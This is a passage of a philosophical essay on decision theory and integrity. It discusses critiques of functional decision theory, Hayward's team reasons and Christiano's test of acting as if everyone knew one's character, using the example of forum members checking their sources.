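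William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two people making a decision are doing the same calculation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours would not. The machines are doing different calculations if the foreign sign means what ours does, but the same calculation with the answers written differently if it means the opposite. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct, and that the same is true of any two physical processes, including people's decisions.

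This is a serious problem for a theory that needs an exact answer, but less serious for everyday use. We can often tell that two people refused to vote for the same reason, just as we can tell that two students made the same mistake in long division without settling what the marks on the page really mean. The difficulty is greatest for people who reason partly alike. One person might skip a check to save time and another because the figure seems obvious, and it is unclear whether a change of mind by one should count as a change of mind by both.

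Schwarz raises a more technical objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If a person's decision procedure in fact leads to cooperation, supposing that it leads to defection means supposing a mathematical falsehood, like a different answer to a sum. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, and Schwarz says we have no good account of what would be the case if one were true. Greene and Levinstein answer that causal decision theory also involves impossible suppositions, because it asks what would happen if a person's body moved differently without any earlier cause. But philosophers have worked on those suppositions for decades and understand them much better.

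### When the others have already chosen

If five members of the forum are careless and all but one of the rest have already checked and posted, the last member knows for certain that one more lapse will be harmless. Under functional decision theory, that member should apparently still ask what would have happened if everyone who reasons the same way had lapsed. The argument from linked choices is therefore one of the few that might show a lapse is wrong even when it is known to be harmless. But it is hard to believe, because the others have already chosen.

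MacAskill gives an extreme example of how strange this can be. You must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but may contain a bomb that will slowly burn you to death. Long ago, an almost infallible predictor simulated your decision and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. You can see that there is a bomb in the left box. Under functional decision theory, you should still take it, because if your way of deciding led you to take the left box, the simulation would almost certainly have taken it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that people who know exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result.

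Greene and Levinstein use functional decision theory to model people who ask "What if everyone did that?", not to defend it as a general account of rational choice. Few of those people expect to burn to death for their principles, and the forum member gives up only ten minutes. But the reasoning is the same in both cases, because the person acts for the sake of a situation they know they are not in. Someone who rejects that reasoning for the bomb needs a reason to accept it for the check.

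Schwarz suggests that people can get the advantages of cooperation more simply, by caring about one another. If Aomame valued her twin's money as much as her own, she would compare totals. The total is $10 if at least one of them cooperates and $2 if both defect, so cooperating never lowers it, and causal decision theory is enough to show this. Caring about others explains most ordinary kindness, but it doesn't help with the threshold version of the forum, where Ben already cares about everyone equally and his check still seems useless.

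### What we can do together

Hayward (2023) reaches a similar position in *Doing Our "Best"?* without supposing that anyone's decision procedure gives a different answer from the one it gives. In the paper's example, Henry is an altruistic graduate who would like to work for political reform. An organisation that advises altruists tells him that reform would do more good than anything else but needs many people, so he should find a well-paid job and give to charity. Henry then notices that his fellow graduates are getting the same advice. Reform is unlikely largely because the people who might have brought it about have all concluded that it is unlikely.

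Better calculation doesn't solve Henry's problem, though it might if only two people were involved. In Regan's button example, someone with no idea what the other person will do might assume an even chance of each choice. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3, so both push. But suppose reform needs 70 of 100 graduates to choose politics. If each of the others is equally likely to choose politics or charity, the chance that at least 69 of them will choose politics is only about 1 in 18,000, so each graduate chooses charity.

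Hayward thinks people like Henry also have what he calls team reasons, which are reasons to play their part in the best plan they could carry out together. But following team reasons is best only if enough others do the same. Otherwise, Henry wastes his effort on a hopeless campaign. Hayward concludes that there is often no single right answer. Team reasons and act utilitarian reasons both aim at the best results, and which kind succeeds depends on which kind people follow.

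This may seem unhelpful to Henry, but it gives norms a more important role than act consequentialists usually allow. If people have a settled habit of cooperating, others can predict that they will, and then an act utilitarian calculation also favours joining in. Hayward gives the example of solidarity in trade unions, whose members may do better when they don't each work out whether their own support is worthwhile. On this view, a norm of checking sources is a rough guide to which checks are worthwhile, and it also makes members' behaviour predictable enough for other people's checks to be worthwhile. People can explain this purpose openly, so the theory doesn't need Sidgwick's secrecy.

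Hayward's argument applies best to a forum that is in trouble. On a healthy one, where 95 members are certain to check, the best joint plan would let 15 of them stop. Team reasons don't determine which 15 may stop, so they can't show that any particular member has to continue.

### Choosing as if everyone would know

Paul Christiano's *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) proposes a way of choosing that does not require counting similar people. The theory recommends whatever would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. If it recommended betraying a friend's secrets, the friend would not have shared them, so the theory recommends keeping them.

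*Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano 2016) gives a version of the idea that is easier to use. Christiano weighs the consequences of each act as any consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he considers the harm of the other person having known all along that he would break it. If he is thinking of passing on a secret, he considers how likely it is that he would never have heard it, and decides as if he did not yet know whether the other person would confide in him.

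A forum member who applies this test has to imagine that every reader knows the member posts figures from memory when nobody will notice. Readers would then ignore those figures or have to check them. But they would not mind if the member always said which figures were from memory. The test therefore allows the member to spend two seconds writing "from memory" next to a figure instead of looking it up.

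The test does not forbid every lie or broken promise. Christiano wrote that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away something he wanted to hide, and that he treated a promise as one consideration that others could outweigh. He thought absolute rules such as "my word is inviolable" demand too much, because the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thought they demand too little, because someone who keeps only the letter of their promises is not a much better ally than someone without scruples. A commenter had a better suggestion for awkward questions, which was to decline some harmless ones too, so that a refusal gives nothing away.

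### Why pretend?

A person's choice does not change what other people already thought. Christiano argues that pretending it does still gives roughly the right answer, because people base their opinions of him on his past behaviour, his reputation, the behaviour of people like him, reasoning about what he is likely to do, and impressions of his character. Each of these gives him a reason to behave well.

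Some of these reasons are causal. What Christiano does today affects what people expect tomorrow of him and of people like him. If others can read his character fairly accurately, being trustworthy also causes them to trust him. The other reasons depend on his choices being linked to other people's. If he behaves badly, similar people are probably behaving badly too, including towards him. And someone who predicts his decision by thinking it through from his point of view will tend to reach the same conclusion. These last reasons matter to Christiano because he follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. A person who accepts only causal reasons would have to give the test less weight.

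All these reasons seem to disappear when nobody will ever find out what he did, nobody knows anything about him and nobody resembles him. It would be natural to expect them to fade gradually as detection becomes less likely. Christiano argues that they don't. Suppose Alice has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. He gives three reasons for thinking that she will react about ten times as strongly in the second case:

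- If she wants to discourage Bob, the penalty has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, because he will face it a tenth as often.
- She has a tenth as much evidence about how people behave when they are that unlikely to get caught, so each piece of evidence counts for nearly ten times as much.
- People are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they think nobody is looking.

Bob's expected loss is then about the same in both cases. He loses 5 units on average if Alice notices half the time and her reaction makes him lose 10, or if she notices one time in 20 and her reaction makes him lose 100.

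The evidence argument is convincing for careful thinking. A reader who catches one wrong figure, and knows that she notices only one in 20, should suspect that there are about 20. If she notices half, she should suspect only two. But her reaction can't keep growing as detection becomes less likely. If Bob's whole reputation is worth 200 units to him, his loss if caught stops rising once the chance of detection falls to 2.5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, his expected loss is at most 1 unit.

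Christiano accepted that the extreme case is different and dealt with it by rounding up. If the best level of integrity for him is slightly below 100 per cent and the best level for everyone else is 100, he is happy to give 100, since he loses little by it and it is much simpler than working out when he could get away with less. This is a sensible policy for someone who cares about other people, but it does not show that a harmless and undetectable lapse is wrong.

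### Critics of the test

One commenter thought the idea was unnecessary. An ideal utilitarian would do whatever had the best results, counting the effects on other people's trust, and ordinary people would win more trust by following ordinary standards than by being straightforward. For example, most of us tell our closest friends that we will stand by them whatever happens, though we would turn them in if they were serial killers. A friend who spelled out the exceptions would seem odd. Christiano replied that making this promise is straightforward if you mean what people will take you to mean. He also mentioned Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and will be rescued only if a driver can tell that they will pay once they reach town. Somebody who always does what is best at the time has no reason to pay after the rescue, so the driver leaves them there.

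Another commenter complained that the arguments support honesty in general but not this particular test. He also doubted that people adjust their reactions to the chance of detection, because they rarely know how likely an offender thought detection was. He thought people forgive a single lapse if the offender makes amends, and stop trusting someone who lapses repeatedly. This is a fair objection to the figure of ten, which assumes that Alice knows the odds, but a weaker one to the test itself, because Christiano claims only that a simple rule is a good approximation when the right behaviour does not depend much on circumstances.

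Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, thought the test was on the right track but worried about cases where the people whose opinions count are hostile. Suppose Anne Frank's family is hiding in your attic in an occupied country. Taken literally, the test seems to forbid hiding them, because a hiding place is useless if the police know what kind of person lives in the house. Christiano had answered that you only need to let people know that you would behave subversively if you opposed the government. Hoffman replied that revealing this is also unsafe, since such regimes punish people for thinking independently even when they agree with the official view.

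He concluded that the test is "too leaky", because any group that is threatening enough can turn its demands into a test of integrity. A quarrelsome forum that admires clever insults could do this in a small way, by treating politeness to outsiders as disloyalty. Hoffman thought the disappointment of Nazi neighbours should have almost no moral weight, though it might matter a great deal in practice. A person therefore has to decide whose trust is worth having before using the test, and Christiano's method of imagining what everyone would think doesn't help with that decision.

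Hoffman also wanted integrity to cover how people think when nobody else is involved. Christiano had suggested elsewhere that people who are running late give overoptimistic arrival times to look good, and come to believe the estimates themselves because they don't want to lie to their friends. Hoffman had the same habit and largely cured it by imagining how the journey would go if he followed his current plan, instead of thinking about when he ought to arrive. After that, he sometimes arrived earlier than he had said. Care with evidence depends partly on separating what one expects from what one would like other people to believe, and a test based on other people's opinions could make that harder.

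About six years after publishing the essay, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed it, but no longer thought that consequences were the only way to judge such principles. He suspected that his attempts to justify other moral intuitions by their consequences had involved "motivated cognition and philosophical error". He had also become much more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him, unless they had agreed to a penalty in advance, such as by signing a contract. He had become more confident in arguments from linked choices, which he thought strengthened the case for common-sense morality a little. He had less conviction about everything in the area, but still tried to behave with straightforward integrity, and considered this an unusually robust conclusion.
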